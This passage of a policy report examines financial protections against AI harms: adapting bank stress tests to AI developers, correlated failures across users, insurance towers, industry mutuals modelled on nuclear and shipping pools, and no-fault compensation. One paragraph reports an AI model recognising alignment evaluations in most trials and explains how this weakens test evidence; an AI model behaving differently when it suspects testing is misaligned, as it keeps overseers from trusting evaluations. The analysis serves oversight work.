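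The Treasury had offered to supply capital to banks that could not raise it privately, and it already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms, so investors could expect someone to fill the gaps that the test revealed. If an AI regulator announced that a developer had failed a stress test, without such an offer in place, lenders might leave and cause the developer to actually collapse. Converting preferred shares would also help a developer less than a bank. Conversion makes a bank better able to absorb losses, but it brings in no cash, and a developer needs cash to pay victims.

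### What investors learned and how banks adapted

*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) used share prices around the 2009 test to show that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that later results also moved share prices and trading volumes more than usual, especially for riskier banks. Investors probably know less about an AI developer's possible liabilities than they knew about banks' mortgages in 2009, so they could learn more from a published result.

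In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Kristle Cortés and colleagues found that the banks most affected by stress tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged more for small loans, although the total supply of credit did not fall. Regulators may welcome some of this caution, but a bank that knows what the test measures can also take on risks the test leaves out.

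In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. Banks could therefore have guessed their results fairly well even though the Federal Reserve kept the details of its models secret.

### The dispute over publishing the test in advance

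The Federal Reserve now tests large banks every year. In its 2026 scenario, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10% (Federal Reserve, 2026). All 32 banks passed, with hypothetical losses of $708 billion (Daly, 2026, *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test*).

Since 2020 the results have also determined a "stress capital buffer" for each bank, which replaced the fixed conservation buffer for large American banks. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

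buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (projected fall in the capital ratio + four quarters of dividends)

Suppose a bank's dividends equal 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. A projected fall of 2.8 percentage points gives a buffer of 3.4%. A fall of 1.6 points gives 2.2%, so the 2.5% minimum applies instead. For a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference between a 3.4% buffer and a 2.5% buffer is $9 billion. The projected fall for the tested banks as a group shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026.

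Banks wanted to see the models because so much money was at stake. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Federal Reserve, complaining that its opaque models led to volatile results. Hintze (2026) says the lawsuit prompted the reform. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board voted 6–1 for new rules on 30 September 2026. The board will now invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, it will base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's two latest results.

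The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out the board's proposed timetable. The board would publish draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before the test, allow at least 30 days for comment, and publish the final versions by 15 February. Full documentation of the models would follow by 15 May. A model change would count as material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1. In *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 says the final rules largely follow the proposal.

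Supporters of publication argue that outside experts can find mistakes in the models and that banks can plan better when they understand their requirements. They also argue that publication is fairer, because a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold works much like a regulation, and regulators normally have to let people comment on a regulation before imposing it.

Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that banks might rearrange their balance sheets to reduce the losses the test projects, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. She also called for exploratory scenarios. Another concern is delay, because the board kept existing buffers through 2027 while it waited for models that reflected public comments. The 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's requirement. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and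 Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented from the freeze, saying he had opposed public comment on the models because it would make the tests stagnate. He also cast the only vote against the September rules.

Barr's worry has a precedent. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a stress test whose model it had published in full. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force and that the test's scenario for house prices was too mild. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008. A regulator can still update a published model, but it may be tempted not to if every change requires a lengthy procedure.

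The averaging rule also makes requirements more stable but slower to adjust. The Federal Reserve expects its reforms to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half. Averaging alone could do this. Each two-year average shares a year with the one before, so the requirement moves by only half the difference between the newest result and the result from two years earlier. If yearly results are independent, this halves the typical swing. But the Levy Economics Institute points out that averaging delays the adjustment when results follow a trend. If the projected losses from an AI model doubled every year, a two-year average would always be 25% below the latest figure.

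An AI regulator could publish the accounting rules and the pass mark, which developers need for planning, but hold back the scenario until the test begins. It could also run an extra scenario each year that does not affect requirements, so that developers would gain nothing by preparing for it.

### Testing a model before release

An AI regime could use three kinds of stress test. The first is run before a model's release and tests what that model might do. The second tests whether the developer could pay and keep operating after an incident, and the third tests what would happen if many users of one model failed together. Only the first is common today.

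The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of 34% of this test, while the latest models in spring 2026 could complete every step. A regulator that relied on test results from the previous winter would have badly underestimated the newer models.

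Results like these help a regulator decide which safeguards a model needs. They do not show how many criminals will get past those safeguards, what the damage will cost, or whether the developer can pay for it.

### Testing whether a developer could pay and keep operating

Suppose a developer, separate from the five in the running example, holds $6 billion in liquid funds, meaning cash and assets it can sell within days. One of its models causes a serious incident. Victims claim $3 billion, the developer loses $2 billion of revenue as customers leave, and lenders refuse to renew $2 billion of loans that fall due the same year.

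| Invented developer | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Liquid funds | 6 |
| Claims from victims | −3 |
| Lost revenue | −2 |
| Loans that lenders do not renew | −2 |
| Result | −1 |

The developer falls $1 billion short. It could have survived any one or two of these problems, so a regulator who tested them separately would have passed it. A single incident can cause all three, so they would probably coincide more often than about once in 8,000 years, the expected rate if each had an independent 5% chance of happening in a given year.

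Customers hear about the incident when the victims do, and may stop using the model until they know whether it is safe. A regulator may order the developer to withdraw it. Lenders do not yet know how large the claims will be, so they have good reason to ask for their money back. New investors hesitate because their money might go straight to victims. The developer's shares also fall in value when it needs to sell some. If its insurer disputes the claim, the developer may have to pay for repairs and lawyers in the meantime.

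Victims also tend to be paid last, because a court may take years to award damages while the loans fall due within months. If the developer covers the lost revenue and repays the loans first, it will have $2 billion left for $3 billion of claims, and victims will get two-thirds of what it owes them. If the law had required it to put $3 billion into a separate fund for victims, they would be paid in full, but the developer would have only $3 billion to cover the $4 billion of lost revenue and loans. The shortfall is $1 billion in both cases, so the separate fund only moves it from the victims to the lenders and staff.

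The developer would probably object that it could cancel its next training run. If this saved $1.2 billion, the developer would pass with $200 million to spare. The regulator therefore has to decide which emergency measures count. In 2009, regulators lowered the banks' targets to reflect first-quarter revenue above what the scenario assumed, but they counted asset sales and other deals only if the banks had completed or contracted them. By the same standard, the developer could count the saving only if its contracts with chip suppliers and data centres allowed it to cancel.

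None of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to take a test like this. The test would be fairly easy to introduce, because it uses ordinary financial accounts and auditors already know how to check cash balances and loan agreements. Choosing the size of the claims would be harder, because the regulator would have little evidence to base it on. The regulator could repeat the test with claims of, say, $1 billion and $10 billion to show how much the result depends on that choice. This developer could pay at most $2 billion of claims before it ran short, so it could cover the smaller amount but not the larger.

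### When many users fail together

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole, published its report on AI and cyberattacks in July 2026. It expects the latest models to give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term. It notes that models can reportedly turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in much less than a day. Banks often need longer to test a patch and install it safely. The ESRB also warns that many banks depend on the same cloud companies, AI providers and free software, so one flaw could disrupt them all.

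It distinguishes between systematic risk, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, and systemic risk, in which the attacks do enough combined damage to impair the financial system. An appendix contains three hypothetical scenarios:

- Criminals use AI to attack small banks and cryptocurrency companies. One bank fails, several cryptocurrency companies suffer catastrophic damage, and worried customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones.
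- A foreign state quietly spies on large banks and financial authorities. Services keep running, but European banks gradually lose business to competitors who know their plans.
- A hostile state attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems while spreading false information. It also leaks the AI model it used, and criminals and activists join in. The attacks severely disrupt key financial services.

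Like the hypothetical developer's test, the first scenario combines direct losses with funding trouble. Depositors leave small banks because they fear an attack, and rating agencies then downgrade those banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

The ESRB wrote these scenarios to encourage discussion. It gives no probabilities for them, and they are not a stress test because they do not include losses for each institution or a pass mark. To turn the attack on payment systems into a test, a regulator would have to say which systems stopped and for how long. Each bank would then report how many payments it could still make and how quickly it could restore the rest.

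All three scenarios also involve an attacker. In the running example, the shared flaw in a widely used model could instead disrupt the companies that rely on it without any attack. The report mentions a similar accident in July 2024, when a problem with software from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses worldwide and, by some estimates, cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. A sector-wide AI exercise should include an accident, because the authorities could not end it by stopping an attacker.

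Regulators have run sector-wide cyber exercises, but not on the failure of a single AI model. In 2024, the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The Bank of England's 2022 exercise simulated the corruption of retail payments data.

Asking each bank about its own recovery can miss problems that appear only when many banks have to recover at once. Suppose 200 banks use the same AI model to process payments. If the model fails, each bank can restore its service within a week with help from a specialist company, and the regulator allows two weeks. Every bank passes when tested alone. But if the specialists can help only 20 banks a week and the model fails at all 200 on the same day, only 40 banks recover in time and the last 20 wait ten weeks.

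To run this test, the regulator has to know which banks use which model. European law requires most financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help. The ESRB warns that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, and some institutions do not have to keep one. So a bank might not know that its customer-service software, fraud detection and outside law firm all depend on the same AI model. The requirement does not cover hospitals and other businesses outside finance, so a test of the whole economy would have to begin with a survey.

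### How stress tests mislead

Regulators tend to write scenarios that resemble the last crisis. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario, unemployment rises while property prices, share prices and interest rates fall, much as they did in 2008. The Levy Economics Institute argues that this leaves out a recession in which interest rates stay high. The test counts the extra income that banks earn from high rates, but mostly omits the fall in value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans they already own. The Institute attributes the smaller projected falls in capital since 2024 to higher projected income, not lower losses. S&P Global (2026) also notes that interest rates do not fall as low in the 2026 scenario, which helped to protect the banks' projected income.

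Silicon Valley Bank, which had not yet entered the annual stress test, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by testing only for intrusions by AI agents because most known incidents are intrusions. The scenario-writing exercises described in the section on estimating could supply events with no precedent. In at least one scenario, the regulator could also reverse an assumption that makes firms look safe, such as that insurers pay promptly.

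Firms can also prepare for the test in ways that don't improve safety. The invented developer might delay paying suppliers so that it holds $6 billion on the day of the test, even though it holds $4 billion for most of the year. Its true shortfall would be $3 billion. The regulator could prevent this by using the average balance over the year, or by choosing the test date after it has passed.

Tests of a single model are also limited because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent trials, a regulator could normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of such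 situations. But if the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests, only the other 100 would be good evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit would rise to about 3%. The regulator may not know how many trials the model recognised, in which case it can't make this correction.

Passing such a test is therefore weak grounds for reducing a developer's buffer. The test of whether a developer could pay does not have this problem, because the regulator assumes the model has already failed.

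## Pooling losses through insurance

The developer in the stress test was $1 billion short because three problems occurred at once. Insurance could have covered the shortfall. The amount of cover a developer can buy depends on the kind of loss, and insurers currently sell very little for the largest AI losses.

### Premiums, limits and layers

A policyholder pays the insurer a premium, usually once a year. In return, the insurer pays for covered losses up to a limit. The policyholder normally bears the first part of each loss, known as the retention.

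The premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's running costs and the cost of holding capital for bad years. For the invented industry's small intrusions, holding that capital costs only $2.6 million, so the premium before running costs is about $203 million. An insurer that covered the shared flaw in full would need nearly $40 billion of capital. Holding that much would add about $2 billion a year and bring the premium to $2.8 billion, three and a half times the expected loss of $800 million.

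An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks. Suppose it also insures a city against an earthquake that has a 2% chance each year of causing a $40 billion loss. The chance of both disasters in one year is one in 2,500, so the insurer might back both policies with the same $40 billion and charge each customer half the holding cost. The AI premium then falls to $1.8 billion. A developer can't save this way with its own buffer, because that money is reserved for one kind of loss. The saving disappears if the same flaw would also cause losses on the insurer's other policies, as it might on those against cyberattacks.

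Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance, from companies that spread risks across many countries and industries. Large policies are usually divided into layers. An insurer that sells "$4 billion in excess of $1 billion" pays only for the part of a loss between $1 billion and $5 billion. For a loss L, in billions of dollars, it pays

min(4, max(0, L − 1))

An insurer that covers the layer of losses between $1 billion and $5 billion pays $2 billion on a $3 billion loss and $4 billion on a $40 billion loss. A stack of such layers, each with its own source of money, is called a tower.

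### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body that insurers fund, applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell chance errors from built-in faults |
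| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One failure can disrupt services across several industries |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and large-scale misinformation can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Records are short, and uses differ widely |
| Information | Nearly as much knowledge of the risk as the customer has | Insurers struggle to check models and safeguards |
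| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Cover limits | Limits that customers find acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | AI can create harmful or biased content |
| Law | Clear rules on what it may cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

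CSIS cites this assessment but gives two counts. In its summary, generative AI fails three criteria and strains five, which leaves one unaccounted for. In its list of key judgments, AI fails three and strains the other six, which better fits the Geneva Association's account of difficulties under all nine. The two organisations also differ on which criteria AI fails. CSIS lists maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information. In its summary, the Geneva Association singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information, and in its full report it expects losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. The Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective, so the reasons for them matter more than the exact count.

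AI losses also differ in how many of the nine criteria they meet. The small intrusions in the invented industry would meet most of them, because they are frequent and their total is predictable. The shared flaw would fail the criteria for maximum loss and frequency. A regulator who asks whether AI as a whole is insurable will therefore get a misleading answer.

CSIS considers the information problem the most fundamental and thinks the other failures would be easier to repair if insurers could see which models their customers run and how they control them. Poor information leads to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, and adverse selection, in which the customers with the worst risks are the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association found signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 businesses in six countries, where firms that had suffered severe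 AI failures showed the most interest in cover. Better information would help insurers set fair prices, but an insurer that knew the chance of a $40 billion loss was exactly 2% would still need the capital to cover it.

### The market in 2026

Most business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and it may require them to pay for AI losses they never priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026.

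Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers with approval don't have to add the exclusion, so the effect will only become clear as customers renew their policies. Some customers will be surprised, since more than 60% of medium and large businesses in the Geneva Association's survey believed their insurance already covered generative AI.

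A few specialist insurers are instead offering AI cover. CFC added it to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $50 million policy would pay for 250 of the small intrusions at $200,000 each, but covering the shared flaw would take 800 such policies.

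Trout and colleagues think coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and test their customers' systems. They also advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier, because three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments. This exclusion would protect insurers from the correlated losses they can least afford, but it would leave a clinic without cover for the shared flaw, even if its insurer paid for ordinary AI mistakes.

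Frontier developers have trouble insuring themselves too. CSIS reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of cover, less than 1% of $40 billion. In the share prospectus (Form S-1) it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, Anthropic warns that catastrophic AI losses could exceed insurers' capacity, as described in the section on liability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the losses could also exceed insurers' expertise. The company also tells investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

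Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such a loss is. It is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect to pass the largest losses on to insurers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion but estimates that it has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. That cash may therefore not be available to victims in a few years.

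### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators have shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because electricity companies would not build reactors while a single accident could ruin them.

First, each operator must buy the maximum private cover available, $500 million per site, from American Nuclear Insurers. The blogger aashishreddy, who writes on AI liability, describes the seller as a syndicate that pools the risk across many insurers.

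Second, if an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of every reactor in the country owe a retrospective premium (a payment due only after a large loss), no matter whose reactor failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adjusts the maximum premium for inflation every five years, and in 2023 set it at about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million due in any one year. With about 95 reactors, this layer totals roughly $15 billion. Adding the first layer and a surcharge of up to 5% for claims and legal costs brings the total to about $16 billion. Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which is close to its size before the 2023 adjustment.

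Third, the law caps liability at the sum of these layers. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if an accident costs more, but has not set aside a particular amount.

If an accident caused $5.5 billion of damage, the private insurers would pay the first $500 million. The reactor operators would split the remaining $5 billion across 95 reactors, at about $53 million each, so a company with four reactors would owe about $210 million. At $25 million per reactor per year, the operators would take just over two years to pay.

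The largest accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, tested only the first step. Insurers paid about $71 million, well within the private cover, for claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left the area. No operator has ever had to pay a retrospective premium, so nobody knows how smoothly the second step would work. Operators do have steady income from selling electricity, which makes them unusually reliable debtors.

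### Shipping

Shipowners insure one another through Protection and Indemnity clubs, which began in Britain in the nineteenth century. Each club is a mutual, owned by the firms it insures. The clubs cover liability for oil spills, collisions, injuries and damage to ports. Members pay premiums in advance, and a club that runs short can demand more from them.

The twelve largest clubs share their biggest claims and together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Under their arrangements for 2024–25, they divided each claim into four layers:

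| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs together |
| $100 million to $3.1 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers |
| Above $3.1 billion | Shipowners in all the clubs, through extra calls up to a cap |

On a claim of $1.1 billion, the shipowner's club would pay $10 million, the clubs together another $90 million, and reinsurers $1 billion. The clubs and their reinsurers paid more than $1 billion after the cruise ship Costa Concordia capsized off Italy in 2012, killing 32 people. Removing the wreck was the largest expense.

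The clubs therefore get most of the money for their largest claims from outside the industry. Reinsurers are willing to provide it because shipping has long loss records and one ship's accident rarely causes another's. An AI pool could not yet reassure reinsurers on either point. Trout and colleagues expect reinsurers' expertise to be important to a developers' mutual, but do not expect reinsurers to provide most of its money.

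Tankers also need cover from a club to dock at nearly all major oil terminals, according to CSIS. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A compulsory AI pool could have similar power over which developers stay in business, so its admission rules would need as much attention as its premiums.

### Designs for AI developers

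Proposals for AI borrow from nuclear power and shipping but differ on who should pay and for which losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, wants the law to require insurance only for catastrophic harm. He argues that markets already punish a company whose product often fails its customers, but do much less about a rare disaster that mainly hurts strangers. A broad requirement would also make developers buy cover for small losses they can afford themselves.

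He favours a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers. Competing insurers may underprice the risk to win business, and with so few customers there is little room for several insurers to specialise. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single firm to cover that firm's own risks. If one of the invented developers put $4 billion into a captive, victims would have a dedicated fund, but the money would be the developer's own, and no outsider would share the loss. The captive might also accept its owner's view of how dangerous the models are.

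In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). Members would put their own money at risk. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong. A mutual would have a reason to investigate, because its members would pay for the next accident too. The section on keeping developers careful covers whether this would make them safer.

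All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, so they have a commercial interest in a larger role for insurance. Trout's earlier work on the mandate is a partial exception, because he states in a note to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he completed it before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

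In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by nuclear operators, as a model and credit it with an important part in the industry's self-regulation. NEIL mainly pays for damage to members' own plants and for power they can't generate after an accident, while American Nuclear Insurers covers claims from the public. NEIL is therefore good evidence that competitors in a dangerous industry can run an insurer together, but weaker evidence that such an insurer would pay large sums to members of the public.

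Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes an industry pool, but one that would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. In the invented industry, Stetler's pool would mostly pay for small intrusions. Those losses are predictable enough for commercial insurers or the developers themselves to handle, so pooling them achieves less than pooling part of the losses from the shared flaw. An advantage of Stetler's pool is that it would handle claims every year, so it would have staff, records and tested procedures when a disaster came.

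*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and owed more than it could pay, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, which make surviving insurers pay the customers of one that fails. Friedman wrote it as a law student and former research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI.

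Suppose the hypothetical developer worth $3 billion is solely responsible for the shared flaw. It pays $3 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving its four rivals to pay the other $37 billion. If they split this equally, each would owe $9.25 billion. Friedman would instead divide the $37 billion according to risk, using a formula that might include computing power, the size of the firm's models and its revenue from AI. A rival responsible for 40% of the four firms' combined risk would owe $14.8 billion.

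Sharing by risk is meant to reward safer firms, but none of the three suggested measures would change if a developer bought a better safeguard or used the same computing power more carefully, so it would owe just as much. The formula would also need a measure of safety, which would bring back the problems with risk weights described in the section on capital buffers.

Friedman's rule would normally apply only after the responsible firm had run out of money. He allows exceptions, such as a fixed dollar threshold, for cases where the firm's collapse would be dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its technology. Rivals' payments could then be loans that the firm had to repay. The rule does not determine who is liable, so it has no effect if the victims can't win against the responsible developer.

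Friedman expects that the residual rule, by making developers liable for each other's disasters, would lead them to form a mutual to protect themselves, as many of the largest American law firms have done to cover claims against them. Without the rule, a developer that thinks its own models are safe has little reason to join a pool with rivals it considers reckless.

### An invented tower for the shared flaw

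Suppose the law requires the five hypothetical developers to form a mutual that can call on each member for further money, up to a cap. The developer responsible for the $40 billion loss pays the first $1 billion. The mutual's fund pays the next $4 billion. Each of the five developers, including the responsible one, then pays a retrospective premium of $2 billion.

| Invented tower | Layer | Running total |
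|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Mutual's fund | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Five retrospective premiums of $2 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| No cover | $25 billion | $40 billion |

The tower covers $15 billion of the loss, or 37.5%. With a 2% chance of the loss each year, it pays an average of $300 million a year toward the shared flaw's expected annual loss of $800 million. Victims would still bear most of the harm unless somebody adds another layer. The section on losses too large for the industry discusses the remaining $25 billion.

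If each developer paid $80 million a year, the fund would take ten years to reach $4 billion, ignoring interest. The shared flaw has about an 18% chance of causing its loss during those years. The mutual could buy reinsurance until the fund was full, or the developers could pay the whole $4 billion at the start. At a holding cost of 5%, the full fund would cost the developers a total of $200 million a year.

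Retrospective premiums look much cheaper. Holding $10 billion in advance would cost $500 million a year, whereas a promise to pay $10 billion after a disaster costs almost nothing until then. This is why nuclear operators can promise some $15 billion without keeping it in a bank. Each developer's payments would average 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. The saving exists only because members have not yet paid, so its value depends on whether every member can pay when the mutual asks.

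The tower could cover a larger share of smaller losses. A flaw that caused $5 billion of damage would use up the first two layers and require no retrospective premiums. One that caused $10 billion of damage would require $1 billion in retrospective premiums from each member. If the shared flaw's cost were as uncertain as its probability, the tower might cover all of it or only a small fraction. The regulator would therefore want to run the stress test described earlier on the whole tower, with losses of several sizes.

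Friedman's rule would remove the cap on the rivals' payments. If the responsible developer could pay only its $1 billion retention and its own $2 billion premium, the other four would owe the uncovered $25 billion, or $6.25 billion each on top of the $2 billion they had already paid. The victims would recover everything if all four could pay. But a rival that could pay $2 billion but not $8.25 billion would also go bankrupt, and the remaining three would have to cover its share.

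### Why a pool of developers might fail

A pool of five developers would spread losses much less effectively than a pool of 95 reactors. By the formula in the section on estimating, sharing independent losses among 95 equal members cuts the standard deviation of each member's cost to about 10% of what it would be alone, but sharing them among five cuts it only to about 45%. Each member of a smaller pool must also pay more toward a given loss. Raising $10 billion would take about $105 million from each of 95 reactors, or $2 billion from each of five developers.

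Admitting cloud companies, chip makers and large deployers to the pool would spread the cost more widely. It would also bring in firms with less control over how models behave, which might demand lower premiums or refuse to join. A law that covered every small developer would add many members but little money.

A cause that affects all the developers would damage the pool more than a shortage of members would. Suppose the flaw is in a software component that all five use, and each developer owes its customers $8 billion. If the rules treat this as one event, the five split the $1 billion retention and contribute $200 million each. Each has also put $800 million into the fund and pays a $2 billion retrospective premium. Each developer therefore contributes $3 billion in total and gets $3 billion back, which leaves $5 billion of its claims unpaid.

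The contract would also have to specify whether the five sets of claims count as one event or as five. If they counted as five, each developer would have to pay the first $1 billion of its own claims. This would add $4 billion for victims, but the money would come from firms already in trouble. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers define in advance what links separate losses into a single event. For AI, the definition could refer to a common model, a common component or a common method of attack, and the choice would change how much developers have to pay.

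Reinsurance from outside the industry would help in this case, because a reinsurer that mostly covers storms and earthquakes would not need its capital for its own AI claims. The clubs use such reinsurance. A developers' mutual would first have to persuade reinsurers to cover it, probably by showing them evidence that members normally keep secret about their models.

Antitrust law is another difficulty because the members compete directly. To set premiums, the mutual would need information about their models, safeguards and plans, and the members could use its meetings to agree on prices or delay a rival's product. If insurance were compulsory and the mutual were the only seller, the five could keep out a sixth developer by refusing to cover it. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine cooperation on safety under the usual antitrust test, which weighs a practice's benefits against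 its harm to competition, but he suggests writing an explicit exemption into the law to remove doubt.

An antitrust exemption could cover safety standards and claims without covering prices or release dates. The law could also require the mutual to admit any developer that meets published standards, with a right of appeal to a regulator, and allow only the mutual's own staff to see confidential information. Shipping's mutual insurance clubs suggest that such a pool can survive antitrust scrutiny. The European Commission opened an investigation into the clubs' agreements in 2010 and closed it two years later without finding an infringement. But shipowners had many years to work out their rules, and the clubs have thousands of members, so no small group of owners can easily dominate them.

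Finally, members may be unable to pay when the mutual calls for money. One of the hypothetical developers is worth $3 billion. If it causes the shared flaw, its $1 billion retention and $2 billion premium equal its entire value before the disaster, and by then customers and lenders may already have left. If it pays nothing, the tower shrinks from $15 billion to $12 billion. If one rival also fails, the tower shrinks to $10 billion and three-quarters of the loss is uncovered.

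These failures would tend to happen at the same time. A disaster at one developer could make investors doubt the others, lead customers to suspend their use of AI, and prompt regulators to order several models offline. The mutual would then be asking its members for money when they found it hardest to raise. The problem is milder for nuclear operators because people still need electricity after an accident, although regulators might close other reactors of the same design.

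The mutual could require each member to hold its $2 billion in safe assets or get a bank to guarantee it. If all five held the money, it would cost them a total of $500 million a year and remove most of the advantage of paying later. A cheaper rule would apply only to members judged unlikely to pay in a stress test. That rule would cost the $3 billion firm $100 million a year, which might drive it out of business or into a merger with a larger developer. Either outcome would make the pool financially stronger but leave it with only four members.

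The law could instead let members pay in instalments, as Price-Anderson does. At $400 million a year, each developer would need five years to pay its $2 billion. Developers could finance that more easily, but the mutual would receive only $2 billion of the $10 billion in the first year. To pay victims promptly, it would have to borrow the other $8 billion from lenders who knew that one of its members had just caused a $40 billion loss.

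## Compensating victims without proof of fault

Even a well-funded mutual insurer pays a harmed clinic only after someone has shown that one of the insurer's members owes the clinic damages. Showing this can take years and cost more than the clinic lost. A no-fault scheme avoids the dispute over who was careless. Victims are paid faster and more reliably, but in exchange they usually accept standard awards and give up some of their right to sue.

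### The bargain in workers' compensation

Before about 1900, an injured British or American factory worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence to get compensation. The employer could win by showing that the worker had also been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had taken the job knowing it was dangerous. A few workers won large sums, and many got nothing.

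Statistics showed reformers that work accidents recurred at fairly steady rates, whoever was to blame for each one, even though nobody could predict who would be hurt next. The American lawyer Crystal Eastman, for example, counted 526 deaths from work accidents in the Pittsburgh area in the twelve months from July 1906. Reformers concluded that injuries were a regular cost of production, like coal, and that employers should pay for them and pass the cost on in their prices. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, Britain passed a compensation law in 1897, and most American states followed between 1911 and 1920.

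American schemes now typically pay an injured worker's medical bills and about two-thirds of lost wages, but nothing for pain. The worker can't sue the employer for negligence but can still sue others, such as the maker of a faulty machine. Suppose a worker loses $30,000 in wages and has $20,000 of medical bills. The scheme pays $40,000. A lawsuit might win $100,000, but if the worker has a 30% chance of winning and the lawyer keeps a third, the worker gets $20,000 on average. Before legal fees, the employer pays more under the scheme, $40,000 instead of an average of $30,000, but it can predict the cost and insure against it.

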